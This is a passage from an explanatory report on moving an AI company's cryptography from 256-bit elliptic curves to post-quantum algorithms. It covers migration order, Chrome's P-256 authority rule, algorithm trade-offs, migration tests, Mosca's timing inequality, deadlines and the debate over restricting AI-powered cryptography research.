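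The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This wording is compatible with the impossibility result because it doesn't require a mark that nobody can remove. The Act doesn't specify an algorithm or a security level, so an auditor can't tell from a provider's statement of compliance which curve the provider uses to sign credentials, how much editing its watermark can survive, or how often its detector wrongly flags human work.

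## Replacing the cryptography: order, choices and tests

A company that runs several of these measures will probably find 256-bit elliptic curves in most of them, and it can't replace them all at once. The order depends on how much damage an attacker could do by breaking each key and how long the company would need to change it. Slow changes have to start early, even if they finish last. An engineer can upgrade the key exchange between two data centres in an afternoon, but a server with a post-quantum root of trust may not be on sale yet, so the company has to require one in its next contract.

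The table applies this to a typical AI company. The times are illustrative.

| What to replace | What an attacker gains by breaking it | Time to change | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange on links that carry weights or prompts | Everything recorded on the link | Days | Turn on a hybrid at both ends |
| Public keys that wrap data keys | Every file encrypted under those data keys | Weeks | Rewrap the data keys under an AES master key |
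| Roots for servers, software updates and model releases | The ability to sign anything below the root | Months | Create a new root and send it to every machine that checks signatures |
| Firmware keys and attestation roots in hardware | The same, on machines nobody can patch | Years | Get suppliers' plans in writing and change the next order |
| Staff login keys | One person's access | Weeks | Start with administrators of the key management system |
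| Keys for single sites and laptops | One site or machine | Days | Let them renew under the new root |

### Recorded traffic, then roots, then individual keys

Key exchange comes first because every day of delay adds another day's traffic to an attacker's recordings. It is also the easiest part to replace. Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older algorithm. That figure doesn't cover connections between a company's own servers, so an auditor has to check those separately.

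The company should also work out what data it may already have lost. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the security consultant John Strand, who recommends listing the company's past and current algorithms. He would also check whether earlier security incidents involved encrypted data that could now be at risk.

The company should replace root keys next. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, argues that a key is more worth attacking the more it signs for and the longer it stays in use. One root key may certify thousands of servers over twenty years, while an employee's key authenticates only that employee. The company should still consider what each key gives access to, and replace an administrator's login key that unlocks the model weights before the root certificate for the canteen's website.

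The NSA's December advisory gives national security operators six steps, and they suit an AI company fairly well:

1. Make an inventory of the cryptography in use.
2. Move secure connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects websites, with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace certificates and code-signing keys.
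5. Update software and firmware to support post-quantum algorithms.
6. Triage systems that nobody can upgrade, and watch for weak cryptography that remains in use.

The numbering is only a rough guide to timing. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that step 4 has to wait for step 3, because a new certificate needs a new authority to sign it. Steps 4 and 5 have to overlap, since a machine can't check an ML-DSA certificate until its software supports ML-DSA. Step 6 should begin in the first month, because hardware takes longest to replace. In its press release, the NSA separately tells operators to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust.

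People disagree about how fast to move to post-quantum cryptography. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call to speed up the move "as soon as possible". R Street Institute warns that operators who take "immediate" to mean they must finish immediately will cause outages by deploying algorithms on equipment that can't handle them. It also notes that only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed the US government's validation scheme by September. The UK's cyber security agency, quoted by Otto, advises most users to take a measured approach but wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up.

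The R Street Institute's warning applies mostly to signatures. ML-KEM already protects a large share of web traffic, so a company has little reason to delay turning on hybrid key exchange. Post-quantum certificates are much newer, and a company that rushes to adopt them may lock out its own servers.

### Why the last old key matters

A trust anchor is a key, such as a root key in a browser, that a machine accepts without further proof. Valsorda warns that authentication is insecure as long as any vulnerable anchor remains, because a forger can choose which anchor to attack.

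Suppose a company has 4,000 servers that install any software update signed under a P-256 root. In January, it creates an ML-DSA root and sends it to every server, but each server would still install an update forged under the old root. In February, the release team starts signing updates with the new key, which doesn't stop forgeries either. In March, the company deletes the old root from 3,990 servers, which protects them from those forgeries. The other ten were switched off for repairs and still trust the old root. If one of them has permission to fetch the key to the model weights, an attacker could get that key by forging an update for that server alone.

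Most of the work therefore brings no protection until the final step, when servers stop accepting P-256. If a manager reports that "90% of servers now support ML-DSA", the auditor should ask how many still accept P-256, because support for ML-DSA only shows readiness.

Old anchors also remain in places people forget, such as recovery images, emergency accounts and cross-certificates, in which one authority vouches for another's key.

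### Chrome's rule on P-256 authorities

According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. This will remove a large set of old anchors from public use, and anyone who visits a site that depends on one will see a full-page warning. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is moving away from the same standard.

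Chrome will reject a certificate chain if any key above the site's own certificate is P-256, whether in the root, an intermediate or a cross-certificate. For now, it will ignore the site's own key, so a site with a P-256 key passes if its intermediate and root use P-384 or RSA, while a site with an RSA key fails if its intermediate uses P-256. The rule applies no matter when the authority issued the certificate.

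Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, downloaded the authorities' certificates and found 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations in Chrome's programme. About 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on one of them by Hurst's count, and about 25% by Google's. Google's authority accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority on the web, isn't affected because its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-384.

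Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, says it chose P-256 because its signatures are smaller and quicker to check, which saved data and time on an enormous number of connections. The larger curve, P-384, seemed to add nothing, because everyone was planning for a quantum computer, which would break both curves at about the same time. This reasoning was sound for the second failure case, in which all elliptic curves fail together, but it left out the first, in which only the smaller ones fail. Hurst at first doubted Valsorda's view that the NSA's advisory pointed to the 256-bit curves, but now says that Chrome's rule supports it.

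The web can make this change in about fifteen weeks for three reasons. Browser makers can set a date and enforce it. Most certificates last 90 days and renew automatically, so more than 99% of the affected ones will expire before the deadline. And every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA, so browsers don't need to be updated first.

A certificate authority also needs another chain of keys to issue from. DigiCert already has 53 elliptic-curve intermediates on larger curves and 11 on P-256. Google Trust Services has more to prepare, because all nine of its elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256.

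An AI company's internal systems may lack some of these advantages. Management can set a date, but internal certificates often last for years, and some machines may not support anything newer than P-256. Chrome's rule also doesn't cover private authorities that a company has added to its own browsers. After 15 March, an employee who opens an internal dashboard under the company's P-256 root will see no warning, so an auditor can't take the lack of a warning as evidence that the company has migrated.

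### Choosing the replacements

The standards fix the sizes of most keys and signatures. In the table, "reply" means what the second computer sends back during a key exchange.

| Choice | Public key (bytes) | Signature or reply (bytes) | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key exchange** | | | |
| X25519 | 32 | 32 | The elliptic-curve problem at 256 bits |
| X25519MLKEM768 (hybrid) | 1,216 | 1,120 | Either X25519 or a structured-lattice problem |
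| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | A structured-lattice problem |
| **Signatures** | | | |
| P-256 | 64 | 64 | The elliptic-curve problem at 256 bits |
| P-384 | 96 | 96 | The elliptic-curve problem at 384 bits |
| RSA-3072 | About 387 | 384 | Factoring |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Structured-lattice problems |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Structured-lattice problems |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 | 7,856 | A hash function |
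| SLH-DSA, largest signature | 64 | 49,856 | A hash function |
| LMS, for about a million signatures | 56 | 1,772 | A hash function, and a signer that never reuses a one-time key |

The common hybrid key exchange, X25519MLKEM768, runs X25519 and ML-KEM side by side and derives the session key from both results. It adds a little over 2 kilobytes of data per connection. Google recommends it to website operators, and it is the most widely available post-quantum option.

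If X25519 has already failed, the hybrid's security depends entirely on ML-KEM, so it offers less protection than its name suggests. The IETF has also specified a hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024, and both of its parts would still be sound after the first failure case. A company that controls both ends of a link between data centres can choose that hybrid, but a public website has to offer whatever its visitors' browsers support.

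The NSA seems to have softened its earlier opposition to hybrids, which Valsorda thinks was meant to keep systems simple. Its rules for national security systems still call for ML-KEM-1024. The December advisory permits hybrids without recommending them, since it only names the specification operators should follow "if needing a hybrid key exchange".

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) goes further and advises combining schemes that have different mathematical foundations. Its 21 members include Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design the lattice schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so this advice doesn't come from people who distrust lattices. Combining schemes adds code that can have bugs, but we think the added protection is worth that risk after a week that brought both a theoretical attack on structured lattices and a government warning about cryptography already in use.

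**ML-DSA** should be the usual choice for signatures. Valsorda sees no new concern about it in the advisory and recommends going straight to it wherever possible. Its main drawback is size. To prove its identity, a server typically sends two certificates and one fresh signature, which together contain two public keys and three signatures. These take 320 bytes with P-256 and 13,831 bytes with ML-DSA-65. The extra bytes are a burden for a website with millions of short visits, but they hardly matter when a server is about to receive 2 terabytes of weights.

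For the public web, Google plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead. A certificate authority signs one digest that covers a large batch of certificates, and each site sends the short path of hashes that links its certificate to that digest. Google expects certificate authorities to offer these certificates very early in 2027. Administrators who log in to servers through OpenSSH can move sooner. Valsorda recommends that they upgrade to version 10.6 and use its new keys that pair ML-DSA with Ed25519.

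The hash-based signature schemes SLH-DSA and LMS would survive the first three failure cases, which makes them attractive for roots of trust that have to last for decades. LMS signatures are compact, but each one uses up a one-time key. If an engineer restores the signing machine from last week's backup, it may use the same one-time key for two different messages, and an attacker who sees both signatures may be able to forge a third. SLH-DSA avoids this danger, but its signatures are larger.

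A publisher could follow CIRG's advice by signing each model with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA. Even with the largest SLH-DSA signature, the two take up about 54 kilobytes, which is negligible beside a 150-gigabyte model. If users' software requires both signatures, a forger would have to break both a lattice problem and a hash function.

Valsorda accepts **P-384 and RSA-3072** only where a system can't yet use ML-DSA, with RSA-2048 as the last resort. RSA-3072 is probably the safer stopgap for a root key, because it relies on factoring, whereas an improved attack on small elliptic curves might extend to larger ones like P-384. P-384 has smaller keys and signatures, and signs faster. A large enough quantum computer would break both, and the warning Tsai quotes from Cloudflare's chief executive covers RSA too.

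A stopgap makes sense only where the company can change the key again soon. A P-384 root on a server may last a year until its ML-DSA replacement is ready, but one burned into a chip will stay for the life of the chip.

Many companies can skip the stopgap. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95% of the certificates Artemis sees at its customers still use RSA-2048 and that none are post-quantum. Those certificates don't depend on the 256-bit curves, so a company that replaced them with RSA-3072 would use time it could spend on ML-DSA.

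### Where migrations go wrong

Most of these mistakes leave the system working normally, so the company has to look for them deliberately.

| Mistake | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Machines still accept the old signature algorithm | Sign a harmless update with the old key and offer it to every type of machine. Each should refuse it |
| Connections fall back to the old key exchange | Connect with a program that supports only X25519. The server should refuse |
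| One layer keeps the old algorithm | Follow a single request from start to finish and list every signature and key exchange |
| Nobody asked a supplier | Block the old algorithms in a test copy of the system and see what stops working |
| Planned work installs an old algorithm | Check every scheduled key change and open purchase order |
| Hardware can't change | Have the supplier change the algorithm on a sample device |
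| New code has bugs | Run the published test cases, including invalid signatures, and compare results with a second, independent implementation |

The company should run the first test before it destroys the old private key, because it needs that key to make the test signature. Destroying the key doesn't remove the need for the test, since an attacker who has broken P-256 can compute the private key from the public key.

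The second test needs a different standard for public services. According to Cloudflare's figures, a website that refused every connection without ML-KEM could turn away as much as 30% of its browser traffic. An AI company might accept the risk of allowing these connections for ordinary customers until they update, but refuse them on links that carry model weights.

Upgrading one layer of a system may not help until another layer changes too. American phone companies, for example, sign caller ID information to show that a number is genuine, and 16 of the 19 root keys behind the system use P-256. Since September 2025, the rules have also allowed carriers' certificates to use P-384. Hurst explains that this doesn't help yet, because the token attached to each call still has to use a P-256 signature, which a P-384 key can't make. A company that gives its AI agents new certificates without changing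 the format of their tokens could have the same problem.

Hurst also found a planned migration to P-256. The organisation that manages the internet's domain name root plans to generate its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline. The plan predates the December warnings. An auditor who inspects only the systems now in use would miss a plan like this.

Suppliers are easy to forget because their cryptography doesn't appear in the company's own code. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs tells gHale that companies should ask every supplier for its post-quantum plans in writing and treat the lack of a plan as an answer. The company still needs to test any plan it receives, because a supplier may believe it has stopped using P-256 and not know about an old backup server that still uses it.

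A new ML-DSA library might have a bug that makes it accept signatures it should reject, and then the algorithm gives no protection, however sound it is. Requiring a P-384 or RSA signature as well would limit the harm until the library has been tested more. A bug that lets an attacker run programs on a server could be worse than a weak elliptic curve, and Valsorda acknowledges that fixing such bugs may still matter more than the migration.

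Crypto-agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding or halting the system, also needs testing. Hurst advises companies to practise changing algorithms on live systems. A company could replace the root of one small cluster every six months and record how long it takes and what breaks. Skelly's target is to replace a weakened scheme "in weeks, not years", and a company can find out whether it can meet that target only by rehearsing.

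Agility also takes spare processing power and memory, which the NSA tells buyers to demand. A device that sets aside 1 kilobyte for a signature can't check one from ML-DSA. A buyer who asks for 50 kilobytes could later use any signature scheme in the table.

### Hardware that nobody can change

Replacement is the only complete fix for a device whose P-256 key or verification code is permanent. It makes sense to start with the devices that guard weights or check other machines' identities. For the rest, the company can reduce what an attacker would gain by forging a signature.

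Suppose a network switch accepts any firmware signed with its maker's P-256 key. An attacker who can forge that signature still has to get the false firmware onto the switch. The company that runs the switch can turn off updates over the network and have a technician install each one by hand, after checking the file's digest against one the maker supplied through a separate channel. An attacker with physical access to the switch could still install false firmware, but a remote attack would be much harder.

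An old device that needs to communicate can sit behind a gateway, a newer machine that handles its outside connections. The gateway uses a hybrid key exchange and ML-DSA, and the old cryptography runs only over a short cable in a locked room. This also protects the device's traffic from anyone recording it beyond the gateway.

If a computer's security chip supports only P-256, other systems can accept its signature as one piece of evidence and ask for another, such as a secret key that the computer shares with the company's login server. The key management system should never release model weights based on that signature alone.

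The NSA also recommends live detection of weak cryptography that remains in use. A monitor can report that a P-256 signature appeared, but it can't distinguish a forged one from a genuine one because both pass the same check. Once a company has moved every machine on a network to ML-DSA except those on a list of exceptions, a P-256 signature from any machine not on the list deserves investigation.

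That list will keep growing unless the company also changes what it buys. Hurst suggests asking a hardware supplier to show how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its firmware. If the change would require replacing the circuit board, the company can still choose another product.

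## Comparing migration time with the time attackers need

A company that has decided what to replace first still has to work out whether it can finish before an attack arrives. The usual test comes from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, who published it in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2015). It needs three numbers:

- X, the years the data must stay secret
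- Y, the years the migration will take
- Z, the years until someone can break the old scheme

The data are exposed if:

X + Y > Z

The company sends its last message under the old scheme in year Y, and that message has to stay secret until year X + Y. If the attack comes before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much useful traffic the attacker gets. A message sent in year t is at risk if t + X > Z, that is, if it was sent after year Z − X. Suppose X is 5, Y is 3 and Z is 6. Messages sent after year 1 are at risk, and the old scheme stays in use until year 3, so the attacker gets two years of useful traffic. Finishing the migration in one year would protect all of it. If Z is only 4, the cut-off falls a year before the migration starts, and even an instant migration can't protect the messages sent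 in that year.

### The version for signatures

Signatures don't keep data confidential, so X doesn't apply. Instead, the relevant quantity is R, the number of years until the last machine stops accepting the old key. If R is greater than Z, then for R − Z years attackers can forge signatures that at least one machine still accepts.

The web shows how far apart Y and R can be. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum key agreement, which protects their secrecy. Those connections still rely on older certificates to identify the website, and the move to post-quantum authentication has barely started.

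For hardware with a permanent key, R runs from the last purchase. If a company buys network switches with P-256 firmware keys until the end of 2028 and uses each one for seven years, it will trust those keys until the end of 2035. Every extra year of buying adds a year to R. In its press release of 2 December, the NSA warns that buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection could lead to lasting vulnerabilities and costly replacement.

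Signed records need a different calculation, because people may have to rely on them long after they are signed. People can dispute a record if X is greater than Z and nobody has renewed the proof of its date. Adding a sound timestamp before year Z preserves the record's value for as long as the timestamp remains sound.

### The deadlines so far

| Deadline | Who | What is due | Earlier deadline |
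|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | EU member states | First steps and initial national plans | None |
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | None |
| Early February 2027 | Let's Encrypt | Begin offering quantum-resistant certificates | Not given |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome | Stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 | None |
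| End of March 2027 | Cloudflare | Be ready to issue a new kind of website certificate | Not given |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems, critical ones first | "Several years out" |
| End of 2027 | Cloudflare | Finish its migration | 2029 |
| 2028 | UK organisations | Find all their cryptography and make a plan | None |
| 2029 | Google | Finish its own migration | Not given |
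| 2030 | US federal agencies | Finish the transition | 2035 |
| End of 2030 | EU member states | Finish high-risk uses | None |
| 2031 | UK organisations | Finish the highest-priority work | None |
| 2035 | UK organisations; EU medium-risk uses | Finish the migration | None |

The UK dates come from National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) guidance issued in March 2025, and the EU dates from a roadmap that member states agreed three months later. Both predate the December findings. The newer US dates are tighter. According to a joint statement published by the NSA, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026 to speed up the transition, and Otto reports that an order that year brought the federal deadline forward by five years. Cloudflare (2026) said it made its own change because AI-accelerated research had made the move more urgent. The Let's Encrypt date is an aim, and *AI found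 critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists it among the industry's responses.

Some of these dates will probably move again. NIST (2026) wants organisations to speed up migration "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the agency will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

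An auditor can learn about Y or R from a deadline, but very little about Z. The entries also cover very different amounts of work. Cloudflare controls most of the software it has to change, while a federal agency may depend on hundreds of suppliers and on equipment nobody can update. The January purchase rule stops R from growing but does not affect machines agencies already own.

### How long earlier changes took

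Past migrations took much longer than most of the new deadlines allow, even when cryptographers had given plenty of warning.

| Old algorithm | Warning | End of use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys | 1998: a purpose-built machine finds a key in 56 hours | 2005: NIST withdraws the standard | 7 years |
| MD5, a hash function, in some Microsoft certificates | 2004: researchers find two inputs with the same digest | 2012: Microsoft revokes the certificates after an attack | 8 years |
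| SHA-1, a hash function, in web certificates | 2005: researchers publish a theoretical attack | 2017: the main browsers reject it | 12 years |

The web finished migrating away from SHA-1 only just in time. Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, and the next month researchers published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

Attackers exploited MD5 before Microsoft had finished replacing it. The makers of Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012, used a weakness in MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature, and infected computers by pretending to be Windows Update. Microsoft had stopped using MD5 for most purposes, but one forgotten licensing service still issued certificates with it. The cryptographer Marc Stevens found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished version of the attack. For that service, the migration time R was eight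 years, which was longer than Z, the time attackers needed.

Migrating a whole organisation takes about as long as replacing a single algorithm. *Mythos-Class Frontier Models as System-Level Disruptors in Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Campbell, 2026) gives a usual range of five to ten years for a small organisation and 12 to 15 years or more for a large one. Chrome's plan to drop P-256 authorities in about fifteen weeks is an exception.

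Chips can't change that quickly. NVIDIA has introduced a new data-centre design about every two years, with Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026. Large cloud companies typically assume in their accounts that a server lasts five or six years. If a chipmaker adds post-quantum attestation to its next design, the last of the older chips may therefore stay in use for another seven or eight years. Intel has promised full post-quantum compliance on new platforms by 2030, so servers bought just before that could still be running in 2035.

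### Why no trend gives the date of a discovery

AI is improving much faster than any of these schedules. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the task horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that trend held, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold over a three-year migration.

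We can't predict from that curve when the next algorithm will be broken. METR can measure a horizon because people have already done comparable tasks and timed themselves. Nobody knows how long a specialist would need to find a practical attack on P-384, because nobody has found one, and there may be none to find. The trend is still a good reason to expect more and better searches for attacks each year, which raises the chance of a discovery.

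Discoveries also come in jumps, whereas the price of computing falls gradually. If that price halves every two and a half years, every attack becomes one bit cheaper in that time. A single paper attacking HAWK-512 removed 42 bits, which would have taken 105 years of falling prices. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without seeing any hint of the attack.

Quantum forecasts estimate when engineers will build a machine that can run Shor's algorithm, which mathematicians have known since 1994, but they leave out algorithms that nobody has found yet. If the newspaper reports of a classical attack are right, a company that took Z for its 256-bit curves from a forecast of quantum computers in the early 2030s would have planned for the wrong threat.

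A few people expected something like the December findings. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had said AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", some of which would break systems in use. These warnings were useful, but planners couldn't have used them to work out when a break would come.

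An auditor can calculate X + Y and estimate the chance of an attack within that time, instead of forecasting Z. If the chance of a practical attack is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 6 years | Within 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 72% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and the yearly chance is probably rising, but the table shows how much a faster migration would help under each guess. A year in which nobody breaks the cryptography is little reassurance, because the chance of a break is at least as high the next year.

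### Three measures under an early and a late attack

The next examples count time from January 2027 and use two invented attack dates. In the early case, a classical attack on 256-bit curves becomes affordable in January 2029. In the late case, 256-bit curves remain secure until January 2035, when a quantum computer breaks all elliptic curves and RSA. The other inputs are also illustrative.

**A recorded weight transfer.** An attacker recorded a model's weights in March 2026, when the company sent them over a connection protected only by X25519. The weights need protection for five years, until March 2031. The migration time, Y, doesn't matter here because migrating can't protect a recording that already exists.

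For example, until the end of 2027 a company might buy servers whose chips use P-256 attestation keys, then switch to a post-quantum design. If it uses each server for six years, its key management system will accept P-256 attestation reports until January 2034.

In a hypothetical treaty, two governments agree to keep signed records of large training runs, and either may challenge a record up to ten years later. They first sign the records with P-256. Negotiating a post-quantum timestamp takes three years, so they add it to all the old records in January 2030.

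| Measure | Attack in January 2029 | Attack in January 2035 | What would help in the early case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded weight transfer | The attacker has useful weights for two years and two months | No exposure | Nothing protects the recording; the company can prepare for the model's misuse |
| Attestation key | Attackers can forge reports for five years | No exposure, with one year to spare | Stop releasing weights on the strength of old reports by the end of 2028 |
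| Treaty record | Either side can claim that the other forged records before the timestamps existed | Sound, with five years to spare | Exchange digests of all the records before 2029 |

The attestation result depends on how long the company keeps buying the old design. If it buys until the end of 2029, its last server retires in January 2036, and forgers have a year even with the late attack. If it sends no weights to the old servers from 2028 onward, it is safe in both cases, but it has to find other uses for machines that are still in good condition.

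The treaty record is the easiest to protect. Each government could hash all its records every month and give the digest to the other. If one side later forged a record, its records would no longer match the digest the other side already held. This depends on SHA-256 remaining secure but requires no new signature scheme, so the two sides could begin within weeks, while their negotiators are still discussing timestamps. They should start as early as possible, since a government that had the attack in 2028 would keep it secret.

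### How disclosure changes the time available

Publishing an attack in full shortens Y because defenders learn exactly what to replace, but it also shortens Z because attackers can copy the method. Anthropic and OpenAI instead announced that the weaknesses exist but withheld the details.

The secret protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. In the account Tangermann relays, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October and OpenAI replicated it in November, which suggests that a second capable group may need only weeks. Campbell cites an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average, and by 5 to 22 months on some benchmarks. Counting from October 2026, a comparable public model would arrive between January 2027 and August 2028, though someone would still have to apply it to the right problem and persist.

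Someone may also have found it earlier. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, already knew. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the discovery "new" and "valid". That is some evidence that nobody knew earlier, though Whitehouse can't speak for every intelligence agency. After Flame, an auditor protecting something a major state wants should at least consider that Z could already be zero.

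Soghoian's main complaint is that defenders can't set priorities without details. NIST's statement names no algorithms and doesn't appear to address the unpublished findings, and the people who know about them are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. Soghoian fears that important systems will fail during an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and sees a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

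The missing details can delay urgent replacements. Suppose a company has 10,000 keys, of which 500 use P-256, and can replace 100 a week. If it knows that only P-256 is in danger, it can replace the 500 vulnerable keys in five weeks. If it instead replaces all its keys in random order, it needs 100 weeks, and the average P-256 key stays in use for about 50.

We think the companies and the government should now name the affected algorithms and keep the methods secret. A capable attacker can already guess where to look from the NSA's list, Chrome's rule and the newspapers. Official confirmation would mainly help organisations that have no staff who follow cryptography. Whether to publish the cost of an attack is harder to decide, because a low figure might tempt more people to try. Even so, saying whether it is closer to a million dollars or a billion would help a company decide whether it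 can migrate its laptops later.

### The dispute over restricting research

The US government is considering going further than secrecy about results. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes three proposals from the NSA:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
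- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.

The sources also say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down. Tangermann reports that it told the *New York Times* it is working with the companies to defend against the threat.

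OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. There is a reasonable case for this, because a new attack is dangerous as soon as it exists. Spies or thieves may steal it from the company that found it. If a company discovers fewer attacks before the migration is complete, there are fewer for them to steal.

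Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but distinguishes both from slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI cites her argument, which is in tension with Altman's remarks a day later. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts also think the controls would harm national security.

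The proposals differ in how they affect Z. Limits on customers could lengthen Z by making it harder for subscribers to find an attack, at least until freely downloadable models can find one too. A research pause lengthens Z only if American companies are the most likely source of an attack that reaches criminals or hostile states. If a foreign laboratory is more likely, the pause does not change Z and takes away the defenders' warning. One Reuters source says the pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

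A long pause would also delay the testing of the replacements. If ML-DSA has a serious flaw, companies would much rather find out in early 2027, while they can still change their orders, than in 2030, after chipmakers have built the algorithm into millions of processors. We side with Goldwasser on this point mainly for that reason, although her company sells encryption products and the AI companies also have a commercial interest in fewer rules.

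The clearance rule has practical problems too. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or would have to stop doing this work. According to one Reuters source, some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results because those results would be classified. The rule would be the strictest US control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict strong encryption software and eventually failed.

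The first-look rule depends on what the NSA does next, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks foreign ones. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw so that people can fix it or to keep it secret for spying. Soghoian thinks that process already leans towards secrecy. A fixed deadline for the agency to warn the public would make the proposal considerably easier to defend.

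### Whether AI also speeds up migration

Defenders can also use AI, mainly to find old cryptography and rewrite code. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal tool that searches the company's code for cryptography and shows what depends on it. Cloudflare's migration target was 2029 when it described the tool in September, but nine weeks later the target was 2027. The tool may have made the earlier date possible, but Cloudflare gave urgency as its reason, so the change is weak evidence that AI saved two years.

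Campbell projects that AI could cut migration time to between two and four years for the most exposed systems. Finding where systems use cryptography might take days instead of months, and teams could plan and change code at the same time. Campbell calls this an analytical projection and notes that no large organisation has yet completed a post-quantum migration with the help of a frontier model.

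AI can't do much to shorten official testing of cryptographic products, certification, suppliers' schedules or hardware replacement. Suppose a six-year migration consists of three and a half years of analysis and programming and two and a half years of waiting for other people and new equipment. If AI makes the analysis and programming ten times faster, the total falls to about two years and ten months. Making them a hundred times faster saves only about four more months.

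An attacker searching for a new method has no equivalent wait. Better models help as soon as they exist, and the attacker can try a promising idea the same day. Further progress in AI will therefore probably shorten Z more than it shortens R for anything built into hardware. A company can narrow that gap by ordering equipment whose algorithms it can change with a software update, because its next migration would then involve much less of the waiting that AI can't remove.
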